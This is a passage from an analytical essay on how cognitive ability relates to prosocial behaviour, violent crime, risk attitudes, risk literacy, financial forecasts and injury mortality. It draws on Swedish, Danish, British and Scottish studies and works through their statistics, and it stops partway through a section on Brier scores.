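From 2012 to 2015 Sweden offered a tax reduction for gifts to approved charities. A donor only had to give the charity his identity number, and the charity reported gifts of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to the tax agency, so more able men gained no advantage from being better with tax forms. The economists counted anyone with at least one such gift as a donor. They measured voting from the electoral rolls of the 2009 European Parliament election, in which turnout was only 45.5%. They also checked whether anyone in the man's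 household had owned a car that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

Men were more likely to give, vote and have an eco-friendly car at every step up the nine-step ability scale. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest, more than three times as likely to vote, and almost twice as likely to have an eco-friendly car. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that, on average, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of giving, a 31% higher likelihood of voting and a 14% higher likelihood of having an eco-friendly car.

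The logical and verbal tests predicted behaviour best, and the economists conclude that fluid ability matters most. This would contrast with the Australian questionnaire study, in which only verbal ability was associated with benevolence. But Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) note in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* that the test battery used from 1980 to 1993 measured general ability well but its separate parts unreliably. The ranking of the four tests is therefore probably the least secure of the Swedish results.

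### From per cent to percentage points

The working paper behind the published article gives the increase in giving as both 41% and 7.1 percentage points, so the average rate must have been about 17% (7.1/0.41). An increase of one SD in ability was therefore associated with a rise from about 17 to about 24 in the number of men per 100 who made a recorded gift over four years.

The same calculation works for the other behaviours. Dividing the increase by the SD of the behaviour, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when a share *p* of people do it, gives a correlation.

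| Behaviour (men) | Average rate | Increase per SD of ability | Relative increase | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 17% | 7.1 points | 41% | 0.19 |
| Voting | 43% | 12.8 points | 30% | 0.26 |
| Eco-friendly car | 12% | 1.7 points | 14% | 0.05 |

Giving has the largest relative increase, but voting has the largest increase in percentage points and the strongest correlation. The correlation for giving is nearly twice the highest correlation for kindness in the pooled personality questionnaires, where most were close to zero.

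Relative figures can be misleading when groups start from different rates. Among about 3,200 women who volunteered for military service, one SD more ability was associated with a rate of giving 6.8 percentage points higher, almost the same difference as among men. The relative increase was only 22%, because more of the women gave to begin with (about 31%). Their voting rate was 8.9 points higher, a relative increase of 16%. The figure for cars was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Women who chose to enlist in those years were unusual, so these results are weak evidence about women in general.

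### Comparing twin brothers

To allow for family background, Elinder and Erixson also compared twin brothers, using 5,890 pairs in their working paper. Across all the twins as individuals, one SD more ability went with 7.6 points more giving and 12.9 points more voting. Between brothers in the same pair, the differences fell to 4.7 points (26%) for giving and 4.8 points (11%) for voting.

The car result hardly changed, at 13%, but was only just statistically significant. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the result is no longer significant in the published article, which uses 5,786 pairs. The results for giving and voting remained significant.

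The economists take the drop as a sign that background explains almost half of the original relation and that much of the rest is a real effect of ability. Two problems complicate this interpretation, as one could make the effect of ability look too large and the other could make it look too small.

The registers identify twins only as two people with the same parents who were born in the same quarter of a year. This doesn't separate identical twins from fraternal ones, so some genetic differences remain in the comparison. Fraternal twins also have more influence on the result, because their scores are further apart. Suppose half the pairs are identical, with scores that correlate 0.8, and half are fraternal, with scores that correlate 0.6. The estimate depends on differences in ability within pairs, and fraternal pairs would supply two-thirds of that variation. A gene that made one brother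 more patient might raise his test score at 18 and also help him keep up a monthly donation at 50, and the comparison would attribute the donation to his intelligence.

Measurement error makes the twin estimates too low. If the test has a reliability of 0.85 and the brothers' scores correlate 0.7, the gap between two brothers has a reliability of (0.85 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.5. Measurement error alone would then shrink the figure for giving from 7.6 points to 7.6 × 0.5/0.85, or about 4.5, slightly below the 4.7 that Elinder and Erixson found. It would shrink the figure for voting from 12.9 to about 7.6, well above the 4.8 they found. On these assumptions, family background explains a good part of the relation between ability and voting, but possibly none of the relation between ability and giving. If the test is more reliable than 0.85, background would explain part of both. Elinder and Erixson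 report that correcting for measurement error left their results nearly identical. This is surprising, because a correction that allows for the similarity of twins should raise the estimates noticeably.

### Education, income and personality

Higher earnings explain very little of the relation. The working paper's estimates barely changed when the economists compared twins with similar income, education and family situation. In the published version, education explains part of the relation, perhaps as a mediator, but income still does not.

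Ordinary schooling may not be what matters, though. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, Elinder's final report on a project funded in 2019, describes a study of the Swedish reform that lengthened compulsory schooling in the 1950s and 1960s and put more emphasis on good citizenship. Pupils in the new schools did not grow up to be more generous, more tolerant or more likely to vote than pupils in the old ones. Universities may have effects that primary schools lack, as they seemed to in the Minnesota study of traditional opinions.

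The army's personality ratings did not predict giving, voting or car ownership either, once the economists compared twins and took ability into account. A psychologist had rated each conscript's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and readiness to take responsibility, and these ratings correlated 0.38 with ability. The ratings were meant to identify good soldiers. A test of compassion might have produced different results, but the registers don't contain one.

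### Caring more or managing better

The economists looked for evidence of motive in a survey that 581 of the conscripts had answered. Men one SD higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 SD more altruistic. The margin of error in this small sample is about 0.08 either way, so the result is probably not due to chance, but it differs from the result in much larger pooled samples, where ability was unrelated to self-described altruism. The survey's terms prevented the economists from linking the answers to the registers, so they could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave.

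Other research suggests that records partly reflect motives. Campos-Mercade, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Social Preferences and Environmental Externalities*, gave 3,718 people chances to earn money by imposing costs on others. Those who declined also produced less unsorted household waste, according to administrative data. So concern for others can affect what people do at home when no experimenter is present, and it may also affect which cars they buy.

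A study of vaccination suggests that part of the Swedish results may reflect abler people being better at getting round to things, rather than caring more about others. Elinder reports that men with higher ability were quicker to get vaccinated against Covid-19, which protects other people as well as oneself, and that this held between twin brothers too. But the difference almost disappeared where people received a pre-booked appointment instead of having to book their own. If abler men had been quicker because they cared more about infecting others, pre-booking should not have nearly closed the gap.

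Giving and voting may work in the same way. A man who means to support a charity has to choose one, set up the payment and supply his identity number, and a man who means to vote has to remember the date of an election that receives little attention. No one has tested giving with an equivalent of the pre-booked appointment, for example by comparing abler and less able employees whose employer deducts a gift from their pay unless they object. If ability still predicted giving among them, the case that abler people want to give more would be much stronger.

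Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, surveyed 271 Swedish men and matched their answers to ability scores from conscription and to tax records. Abler men were more willing, hypothetically, to give to charity, but they wanted the state to redistribute less income. On a scale from 0 (no redistribution) to 100 (everyone has the same income after tax), men who scored one SD higher in ability preferred a level 5 points lower than men of similar age, education and childhood class. The abler men's higher incomes and stronger belief that success comes from effort together accounted for about a quarter of this difference.

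A man who gives 500 kronor a year and votes for lower taxes may do less for the poor than a man who gives nothing and votes for higher taxes, even though only the first would seem generous from the donation register alone. Which man does more depends on what taxes achieve, and people disagree about that for reasons other than selfishness.

### What the registers leave out

The gifts in the tax register make up only 47% of what the approved charities received. The rest came from bequests, organisations, and small or anonymous gifts from individuals. A man who drops coins into a collection box every week therefore counts as a non-donor.

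The registers don't record help such as driving a neighbour to hospital or sitting with a dying relative. Less able men could do more of this without it appearing in the data, and Elinder and Erixson mention that these men might be equal or better at volunteering.

It is also unclear how much good the recorded acts do. A gift counts equally whether it pays for a life-saving medicine or a wasteful campaign, and a car that can run on ethanol counts as eco-friendly even if its owner fills it with petrol. Ability may help people choose effective charities, but a yes-or-no record of giving can't confirm this. The good done by voting is even harder to judge, because whether a vote helps other people depends on which party gets it.

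### Giving and volunteering in other countries

Surveys elsewhere mostly agree with the registers. Elinder and Erixson report that Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) followed people in Britain born in 1970 and found that one SD higher childhood intelligence went with 38% more voting. They also cite Wiepking and Maas (2009), who found that one SD higher verbal ability went with 18% larger donations, and a study by Kevin Denny in which people with better literacy volunteered more than others with the same education. Falk and colleagues (2018) found a tiny positive relation (0.04 SD) between self-rated maths skill and self-rated altruism in many countries.

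The British survey estimate for voting is close to the Swedish one, which came from electoral rolls. This is reassuring because people often claim in surveys to have voted when they did not.

Family comparisons outside Sweden are rarer. *Learning to give* (2026) examines brothers and sisters from Wisconsin using polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences associated with longer education or better test performance. It concludes that both genes and shared upbringing contribute to the relation between education and prosocial behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the Swedish twin results, because not all the twin pairs were genetically identical.

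### Giving as memory fades

Researchers can also follow the same people as their cognitive ability changes in old age. A person's upbringing and genes stay the same, so they cannot explain why she gives less at 80 than at 70. Russell James did this with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, and found in 2011 that people gave less to charity as their cognitive ability declined.

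*Why are the oldest old less generous* (Wiepking and James, 2013) used 85,607 interviews from the same survey and measured memory by how many of ten words a person could recall after about five minutes. People who on average recalled one word more than others had 16% higher odds of giving over $500 a year. When a person recalled one word fewer than usual, their odds fell by only 4%. Starting from a 42% chance of giving, those changes amount to about 4 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Much of the difference in giving between people with good and poor memories may therefore come from something other than memory, although a single ten-word test is a noisy measure of decline.

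Memory explained little of the fall in giving among the very old. They gave less mainly because they went to church less often, and church is where many Americans are asked for donations. Cognitive decline can also reduce giving for reasons unrelated to generosity. For example, a woman with dementia may stop giving because her son now pays her bills.

James also gave 18 narrow cognitive tests to 331 healthy people with an average age of 76. In *Cognitive skills in the charitable giving decisions of the elderly* (2011), he reports that only spatial memory and drawing predicted giving. He notes that spatial memory and social emotions may involve related brain areas. However, about one of the 18 tests should appear to predict giving by chance alone, and neither skill is an obvious source of kindness. The Swedish spatial test was a weaker predictor than the logical and verbal ones.

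For volunteering, the direction of cause is unclear. *Identifying pathways to increased volunteering in older US adults* reports that people with cognitive impairment were 23% less likely to volunteer four years later. The figures for physical limitations and strokes were almost the same (21% and 22%), so impairment may just make it harder to take part. Helping others may also slow cognitive decline. Sae Hwang Han and colleagues followed 31,303 Americans from 1998 to 2020, and HealthDay's *Helping others linked to higher level of cognitive function* (2025) reports that those who helped others declined more slowly. The association was about as strong for informal help to friends and neighbours as for organised volunteering. If helping does slow decline, that will partly explain any correlation between ability and helping in old age, but it cannot explain the Swedish results, because those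 people were tested decades before they gave.

### Violent crime

Ability could also be related to how much harm people do. Frisell and colleagues linked the conscription scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to the national conviction register up to 2009. They counted non-sexual violence such as assault, robbery, threats and homicide.

Men with lower scores had more convictions across the whole range of ability. In the sample of full brothers, 6.6% had been convicted of a violent crime. The researchers' model implies a rate of about 11% for men one SD below average ability, 5.5% for men of average ability and 2.4% for men one SD above. The relation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town where a man grew up.

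Comparing brothers changed the relation between ability and conviction much more. The coefficients in the table show how much the risk of conviction rises with each step down the nine-step ability scale, and a figure closer to zero means a weaker relation. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of what test noise would produce if family background played no part, assuming a reliability of 0.8 to 0.9.

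| Brothers | Men compared as individuals | Each man compared with his brother | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

Noise can explain the small drop in the relation among half-brothers raised apart, but not the larger drops among brothers who shared a home. Something in those homes seems both to lower boys' scores and to make them more violent, and the researchers suggest neglect or poor parenting. About half of the original relation remains when full brothers are compared, and the true share is larger if noise caused part of the drop.

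That remainder need not be an effect of ability. Comparing brothers removes the influence of anything in which they are more alike than they are in ability, but not the influence of traits in which they are only about as alike. The most plausible such trait is impulsiveness, in which brothers are probably about as alike as they are in ability. If impulsive boys do worse on tests and also get into more fights, comparing brothers will not remove its influence. The comparison can even exaggerate the influence of experiences that brothers don't share.

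### Offending or getting caught

A conviction requires a victim or witness to report the crime, the police to find the offender and a court to find him guilty. More able offenders may be better at avoiding each of these steps. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result, because less able offenders may be easier to identify, more truthful under questioning and less successful in court.

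Differences in the chance of being caught are unlikely to explain the whole gap in convictions. If men one SD below and one SD above average ability were equally violent, the police and courts would have to catch the less able men more than four times as often to produce conviction rates of 11% and 2.4%. The weaker relation between full brothers implies rates of about 8% and 3.6%, so the less able men would have to be caught just over twice as often, which is less far-fetched. But the register shows whether a man had any conviction in 35 years, and repeated offending narrows the effect of differences in the chance of being caught. If one man has a 20% chance of conviction for each offence and another has a 10% chance, their chances of at least one conviction after ten offences are 89% and 65%.

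Self-reports of crime do not depend on whether offenders are caught or convicted. Earlier researchers found that people with lower ability also admit to more delinquency in questionnaires, and some claimed that the relation is about as strong as in official records. This is evidence that the relation in official records does not arise only because less able offenders are caught more often, provided that abler offenders are not also better at concealing their offences in questionnaires.

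A more recent Swedish study, described in AlphaGalileo's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods*, found the same basic pattern. Men with higher ability at conscription were less likely to be convicted later, whether or not they had a convicted parent. The study also measured crime by convictions.

Frisell and colleagues' results on violent crime don't show whether abler people do less harm overall. Large-scale fraud, unlike assault, requires a position of trust and some skill with accounts, which abler people are more likely to have. An embezzler can also ruin more people than someone who commits an assault, and is probably harder to catch.

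Avoiding violence does not require much concern for other people either. A man who stops to think of prison or losing his job may walk away from a fight without caring about his opponent. This would fit the earlier finding that ability is related to impulsive and criminal behaviour but not to psychopathy as a whole.

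## Risk in the laboratory and in surveys: attitudes, errors and expectations

Economists have often claimed that people with higher cognitive ability are less risk-averse. This claim is about attitudes to risk rather than recognition of danger, because participants in most of the experiments behind it know the odds. A typical task offers a choice between $50 for certain and a coin toss that pays $120 or nothing. The coin toss has an expected value of $60, which is the average amount it would pay over many repetitions. Someone who prefers the $50 is risk-averse, and someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value is risk-neutral.

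Turning down the coin toss looks less sensible to a person who thinks of it as one of many small gambles in her life. If she took a hundred of them, she would have about a 96% chance of ending up with more than the $5,000 she could have had for certain. Thinking of a small gamble this way takes mental effort, so people with higher cognitive ability may do it more often.

The largest test of the claim is the meta-analysis *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019). A negative correlation in the table means that people with higher cognitive ability were less risk-averse.

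| Kind of gamble | Studies | People | Correlation between ability and risk aversion | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 97 | 90,723 | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Gains and losses mixed | 41 | 50,936 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Losses only | 12 | 4,544 | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.04 |

The relation between cognitive ability and risk aversion for gains is statistically significant but very weak. With a correlation of −0.07, the more able of two randomly chosen people is also the more risk-averse 48% of the time. Lilleholt concludes that there is no relation for losses or mixed gambles. The evidence for this is good for mixed gambles but weak for losses, where the estimate is almost the same as for gains and only the margin of error is wider.

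The results of the studies of gains also varied far more than chance would explain. By a rough calculation, this spread implies that the true relation would be zero or positive in about a quarter of comparable studies. Playing for real money made no clear difference, although some earlier researchers had found the relation only in hypothetical choices.

Other preferences are more closely related to ability. Lilleholt cites pooled correlations of −0.23 between ability and preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and of 0.24 between ability and cooperation. The cooperation figure comes from only five studies with 1,123 people.

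### How mistakes can look like caution

Even the weak relation for gains may come from the way researchers measure risk aversion. Many use a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, in which the riskier one becomes more attractive with each row. A person who understands the task picks the safer lottery in the first few rows and then switches. The more often she picks the safer lottery, the more risk-averse she appears.

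In a popular list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, designed by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, a risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times. Someone who ignores the amounts and chooses at random picks it five times on average, so she looks slightly cautious. On a ten-row list where a risk-neutral person picks it seven times, she still averages five and looks reckless, although her choices show nothing about her attitude to risk on either list.

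Few people choose entirely at random, but most make some mistakes. Suppose that a person really prefers the safer lottery in *k* of the ten rows, and that in any row there is a probability *e* that she stops thinking and picks at random. Half of her random picks will match her preference anyway. She therefore picks the safer lottery with probability 1 − *e*/2 in each of the *k* rows where she prefers it, and with probability *e*/2 in each of the others. Her expected number of safe choices is

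*k*(1 − *e*/2) + (10 − *k*)*e*/2 = *k* + *e*(5 − *k*)

Mistakes therefore pull everyone's number of safe choices towards five. If a risk-neutral person picks at random in one row out of five (*e* = 0.2), she will average 4.2 safe choices on a list where the right number is 4, and 6.6 where it is 7. If less able people make more mistakes, they will look more cautious than abler people on the first list and less cautious on the second, even if everyone has the same attitude to risk.

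### The same people on two lists

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, showed that this can happen. They gave a sample of the Danish public two different lists and got correlations with opposite signs. An earlier working paper, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013), gives the details. The national statistics office invited a random sample of adults to take part online, and about 11% did. Participants had ten minutes to solve 20 matrix problems. They also filled in a ten-row list, and the researchers played out one randomly chosen row for real money. About a year later, many participants filled in another list.

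In every row, a coin toss decided what each lottery paid.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery (kroner) | 30 or 50 | 25 or 45 |
| Riskier lottery, top row | 5 or 60 | 2 or 40 |
| Riskier lottery, bottom row | 5 or 220 | 5 or 215 |
| Safe choices by a risk-neutral person | 2 | 5 |
| Safe choices by a person of average caution | 3 | 7 |
| The same person, choosing at random in one row out of five | 3.4 | 6.6 |
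| Correlation between ability and safe choices | −0.085 | 0.129 |

The participants were mildly risk-averse on average. The rows for a person of average caution use the researchers' estimate of that average and the formula above. They show why List B produced a positive correlation even though a risk-neutral person would make exactly five safe choices on it. A mildly cautious person should make seven, so her mistakes make her look more daring than she is.

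The 793 people who gave usable answers to both lists showed the same reversal, with correlations of −0.12 on List A and 0.10 on List B. If higher ability made people less cautious, the abler people in this group should have looked less cautious on both lists.

Andersson and colleagues then combined the answers to both lists to estimate how risk-averse people were and how erratically they chose. People with higher cognitive ability seemed less risk-averse when the researchers assumed that everyone was equally erratic. When the researchers dropped that assumption, they found that more able people were less erratic and that their attitude to risk no longer differed clearly from other people's.

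The distinction also matters outside the laboratory. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, staying out of the stock market may suit them, and there is little reason to interfere. If they stay out because they find the choice confusing, simpler products or better advice could make them richer without exposing them to risks they would mind.

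### Two pooled analyses that disagree

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* applied the same explanation to 30 studies with 18,422 participants. Overall, ability correlated −0.03 with risk aversion (margin of error −0.08 to 0.02). The average correlation was −0.10 for tasks in which random choices look cautious and 0.02 for balanced tasks. Task design explained the differences between studies far better than the type of ability test or task length did.

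The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The correlation should have been clearly positive in tasks where random choices look like risk-taking, but it averaged only 0.01. A statistical model that allowed for other differences between the tasks gave stronger support. It estimated that the correlation is 0.26 lower when the riskier option always has the higher expected value than when it never does.

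Lilleholt had looked for the same pattern and not found it for gains, so he argued that the relation was probably not just a product of mistakes. His analysis included a wider range of tasks, such as games in which people learn the odds by playing, while the later one included only tasks that state the odds. Both analyses compare studies that differ in many other ways, such as who took part. The Danish experiment is better evidence on this point because it gave different lists to the same people. The disagreement is over whether the true correlation is zero or about −0.07, and neither value would help predict how a particular person will behave.

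Ability is more clearly related to consistency. Among 672 students in Zurich, about 6% switched back and forth between the safer and riskier options on a list, which someone with a settled attitude to risk would have no reason to do. Students who solved more matrix problems did this less (a correlation of −0.21). Abler people may therefore be no bolder than others, but they are more likely to make choices that fit their own attitude to risk.

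Intelligence could improve people's decisions even though it is unrelated to their willingness to take risks, because neither caution nor daring is a mistake in itself when people know the odds. Lilleholt notes that ability is, however, strongly related to how well people understand and evaluate risks. Given both findings, he worries that some people who understand risks poorly may take too many, while others who understand them well may take too few.

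### Measuring risk literacy

Risk literacy is the ability to interpret information about risks, and psychologists often measure it with the Berlin Numeracy Test. The standard version has four questions about probabilities and proportions. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* quotes one, which asks how many times, on average, a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws. Three of the five sides are odd, so the answer is 30. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* quotes the test's developers, who describe the skill it measures as "important for accurately interpreting and acting on information about risk".

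The test is hard. American students answered an average of 1.52 of the four questions correctly, according to *Assessing Risk Literacy Skills*, and participants in the developers' own study averaged 1.6. Researchers who study the general public add easier questions because too many people would otherwise score close to zero. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, for example, used a question about whether 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 is the biggest risk.

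The test has no gambles to accept or refuse, so a timid person and a bold one can get the same score. This makes it a better starting point for studying the recognition of risk than a list of lotteries. But a high score only shows that someone can handle numbers she already has, not that she would look for them or notice a danger nobody had quantified.

Numeracy overlaps with cognitive ability, so to show that it matters separately, researchers have to compare people of equal general ability and check whether the more numerate ones judge medical or financial risks more accurately. This is plausible because many of the relevant methods can be taught. A nurse who has learned to interpret a screening test may judge its results more accurately than a lawyer of higher general ability who has not.

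### What a positive test result means

Doctors regularly have to explain such results to patients. Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students*, gave the Berlin test to 84 general practitioners and 92 medical students, and also gave the doctors a problem about breast cancer screening. Such problems are difficult because the answer depends on the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

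Suppose 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

The tempting answer is 90%, but that is the chance that a woman with cancer will test positive, not the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The correct calculation is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.09

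so the chance is about 9%.

The problem is much easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. Imagine 1,000 women at the screening:

- 10 of them have cancer, and 9 of these test positive.
- 990 are healthy, and about 89 of these test positive.

Of the 98 women who test positive, 9 have cancer, or roughly one in eleven. Most positive results are false alarms because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer.

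A positive result on the same test is much more likely to mean cancer in a clinic for women with suspicious symptoms. If 10% of them have cancer, then 100 of every 1,000 do, and 90 of these test positive. Of the 900 who don't have cancer, 81 test positive. So 90 of the 171 women who test positive have cancer, or 53%. A doctor who remembers only that the test "is 90% accurate" would give both groups the same wrong estimate of their risk.

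Ability probably helps people solve the version with percentages, because they have to work out which numbers to combine and in what order. The version with counts needs little more than addition and a comparison. The gap in understanding between more and less able people may therefore depend partly on how a doctor or leaflet presents the risk.

### What people expect of their own finances

In ordinary life, people have to judge risks without the numbers that test problems supply. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) compared people's financial expectations with what later happened to them. It used 247,234 forecasts from 36,312 people in a British household survey, which asked every year whether they expected to be better off financially, worse off or about the same a year later.

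Dawson followed the same people for years and could check each forecast against its outcome, a clear advantage over much of the earlier research on optimism. If most people say they are less likely than average to get divorced, some of them must be wrong, but a researcher who doesn't follow them can't tell which ones.

He counted a household as better off if its income, adjusted for inflation and household size, had risen by more than 5%, and as worse off if it had fallen by more than 5%. The table gives the share of all forecasts in each combination.

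| Forecast | Became worse off | Stayed about the same | Became better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| About the same | 23% | 15% | 25% |
| Better off | 8% | 4% | 10% |

By this measure, 31% of the forecasts were right, 35% were too optimistic and 34% were too pessimistic. The share that were right was only slightly better than chance, since about 29% would have been right if the forecasts had been randomly reassigned among the respondents.

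The survey had also tested people's memory, verbal fluency, subtraction, reasoning with number sequences and practical arithmetic. Dawson combined the results into one score and removed the effect of age. All else being equal, people with the highest ability showed 34.8% less over-optimism than those with the lowest. They were 22% more likely to be realistic and 53.2% more likely to be pessimistic.

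The result supports the view that abler people judge risks more accurately, though the gain is smaller than the headline figure for optimism suggests. Even if the ablest people were right 22% more often than the average respondent, they would have been right only 38% of the time. The comparison is also between people at the top and bottom of the ability scale, so two people chosen at random would usually differ by much less.

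Much of the fall in over-optimism seems to reflect a shift towards pessimism, not just greater accuracy. Too much pessimism may still do less financial harm than too much optimism, because a family that wrongly expects a bad year saves more than it needs to, while one that wrongly expects a good year may take on debts it can't repay. Ability could therefore protect people from financial trouble even if it made their forecasts little more accurate.

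### Unstable incomes and other explanations

The way Dawson scored the forecasts affects these figures. Nearly half of the forecasts came from people who expected no change and whose household income then moved by more than 5%. Someone who expected things to stay about the same and got a 6% rise counts as pessimistic, although she may well feel she was right. The question asked how people would be doing financially, so they may have been thinking of their debts or rent as well as their income. A couple who have a baby on an unchanged income may count as worse off, because the same money has to support more people.

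Differences in people's circumstances could also explain part of the relation with ability. People with lower ability may live in conditions that make their finances harder to predict (PsyPost, 2023). For example, a civil servant on a fixed pay scale can forecast next year's income better than a casual worker whose shifts change every month, even if the casual worker is the better judge of risk. If the incomes of more able people also tend to rise faster than they expect, these people will look more pessimistic for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

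Dawson told PsyPost that the mechanism is still unknown. People with higher cognitive ability may process the relevant information better, or they may be better at resisting wishful thinking. Researchers could test this by asking people to forecast the finances of a stranger whose circumstances they know. If those with higher ability were more accurate about strangers too, they would probably be better at processing information, but if they were more accurate only about their own finances, resistance to wishful thinking would be the more likely explanation.

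### Noticing that something is wrong

Dawson suggests that optimism is a quick, intuitive response, and that people with higher ability are better able to override it. He cites experiments in which abler people were less prone to several other biases. They were less overconfident, less likely to believe after an event that they had seen it coming, and less likely to continue a bad project because they had already spent money on it. They were also less affected by framing, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when the wording changes.

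Ability can only help in this way if a person realises that her first reaction needs checking. Suppose a surgeon tells one patient that 90% of people survive an operation and tells another that 10% die. The operation may sound safe to the first patient and dangerous to the second. Because each has heard only one description, even a very able patient has nothing to alert her to the influence of the wording. A patient who heard both could easily see that they mean the same thing. An experiment that shows people both versions may therefore exaggerate how much ability protects them in ordinary life, where they usually hear only one.

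Some people also get the drill-and-hammer puzzle wrong because they miss the trick, even though they could easily do the arithmetic. Householders get no warning when they are about to overestimate next year's income.

People find it harder to notice biases in their own judgement than in other people's, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. A man who thinks he is being realistic about his business has no reason to check whether he is too optimistic, however good he would be at checking. He may even use his intelligence to find arguments for what he already believes, which is a particular danger when people disagree about a risk for political reasons. Keeping a written record of his forecasts would help, because he could compare them with what happened even if he had not noticed the bias when he made them.

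## Risk in the world: injuries, forecasts and disputed dangers

People with higher cognitive ability have fewer fatal accidents. This may be because they see dangers more accurately, but that is much harder to show. Better evidence on how accurately people see dangers comes from numerical forecasts of future events, which can be checked against what happens.

### Childhood ability and death from injury

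On 4 June 1947, about 94% of the children born in 1936 and attending Scottish schools took the same 45-minute intelligence test. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of 65,765 of them to death records up to 2015, when the survivors were about 79.

The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups of people of the same age die of a particular cause. For injury, the ratio was 0.81 per SD of ability (margin of error 0.75 to 0.86), after allowing for age and sex. People 1 SD above average therefore died of injury at 81% of the rate of people of average ability. The ratios multiply, so their rate was about 66% (0.81 × 0.81) of the rate for people 1 SD below average. One statistical check suggested that the ratio changed as the group aged, so 0.81 is best read as a lifetime average. Calvin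 and colleagues cite a Danish study with almost the same figure (0.82) and others with somewhat stronger relations (0.71 and 0.76).

Social position is an obvious confounder, since children from richer families may score higher on tests and also live in safer places. Calvin and colleagues had details of fathers' occupations, overcrowding at home and absence from school for only 4,031 people. In this smaller group, ability had no clear relation with deaths from external causes, but these include suicide as well as injury, so there is no adjusted figure for injury alone. The result is also weak evidence against a relation, because the group had few deaths. The margin of error around 0.81 implies roughly 800 deaths from injury in the whole cohort, and so only about 50 in the smaller group. With so few, a true ratio of 0.81 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.6 to 1.1.

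For the causes of death that Calvin and colleagues could test, allowing for childhood social position weakened the relation with ability by 7% to 26%. If the relation with injury shrank by 26%, the ratio would rise from 0.81 to about 0.86. Calvin and colleagues add that earlier studies of death from injury, including one of Swedish conscripts, also found that social background made little difference. The same seems to be true of death from any cause. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* describes a pooled analysis of 16 cohorts in which one SD higher childhood ability was associated with a 21% lower risk, and allowing for childhood social position changed this very little.

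### Avoided harm is not recognised danger

Even if upbringing explains little, abler people may have fewer accidents because they end up in safer jobs and homes. Many of the men in the Scottish cohort started work in mines and shipyards. A miner may know which tunnels are likely to collapse and still die in one, because mining is the work he could get. A clerk who got his job by doing well at school will probably be safe at work even if he never thinks about safety, so his ability protects him without helping him to recognise danger.

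The other causes of death also suggest that something besides alertness is involved. Ability was related to death from dementia (ratio 0.84) nearly as strongly as to death from injury, although few people could have avoided dementia by noticing a danger in time. Respiratory disease had the strongest relation (0.72). Smoking probably explains part of this, and cancers unrelated to smoking had almost no relation with ability (0.96). Abler people may have taken the warnings about cigarettes more seriously, which would count as recognising a risk. But in a second Scottish sample, adjusting for smoking weakened most of the relations by only 12% to 27%.

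The mortality records do not show how people judged risks. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare people who face the same hazards. They could ask workers on one building site to judge how likely various accidents are, check the answers against the site's records, and then see who gets hurt. If the abler workers judged the odds better and had fewer accidents, it would be reasonable to think that their better judgement helped to prevent them.

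### Scoring a forecast

In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, launched a forecasting tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear device within a given three-month period or China having a serious outbreak of bird flu. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who took part for two years and made forecasts on an average of 121 of the 199 questions.

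The tournament used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 2. Suppose Maria says there is a 90% chance that a president will still be in office next month, and Tom says 60%. If the president is still in office then, Maria scores (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)², or 0.02, and Tom scores 0.32.

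| | Maria (90%) | Tom (60%) | Someone who always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president stays | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| The president falls | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Average, if such presidents stay 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Maria does better on average, although she was overconfident and a single unlucky question would make her look far worse than Tom. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

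2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)²

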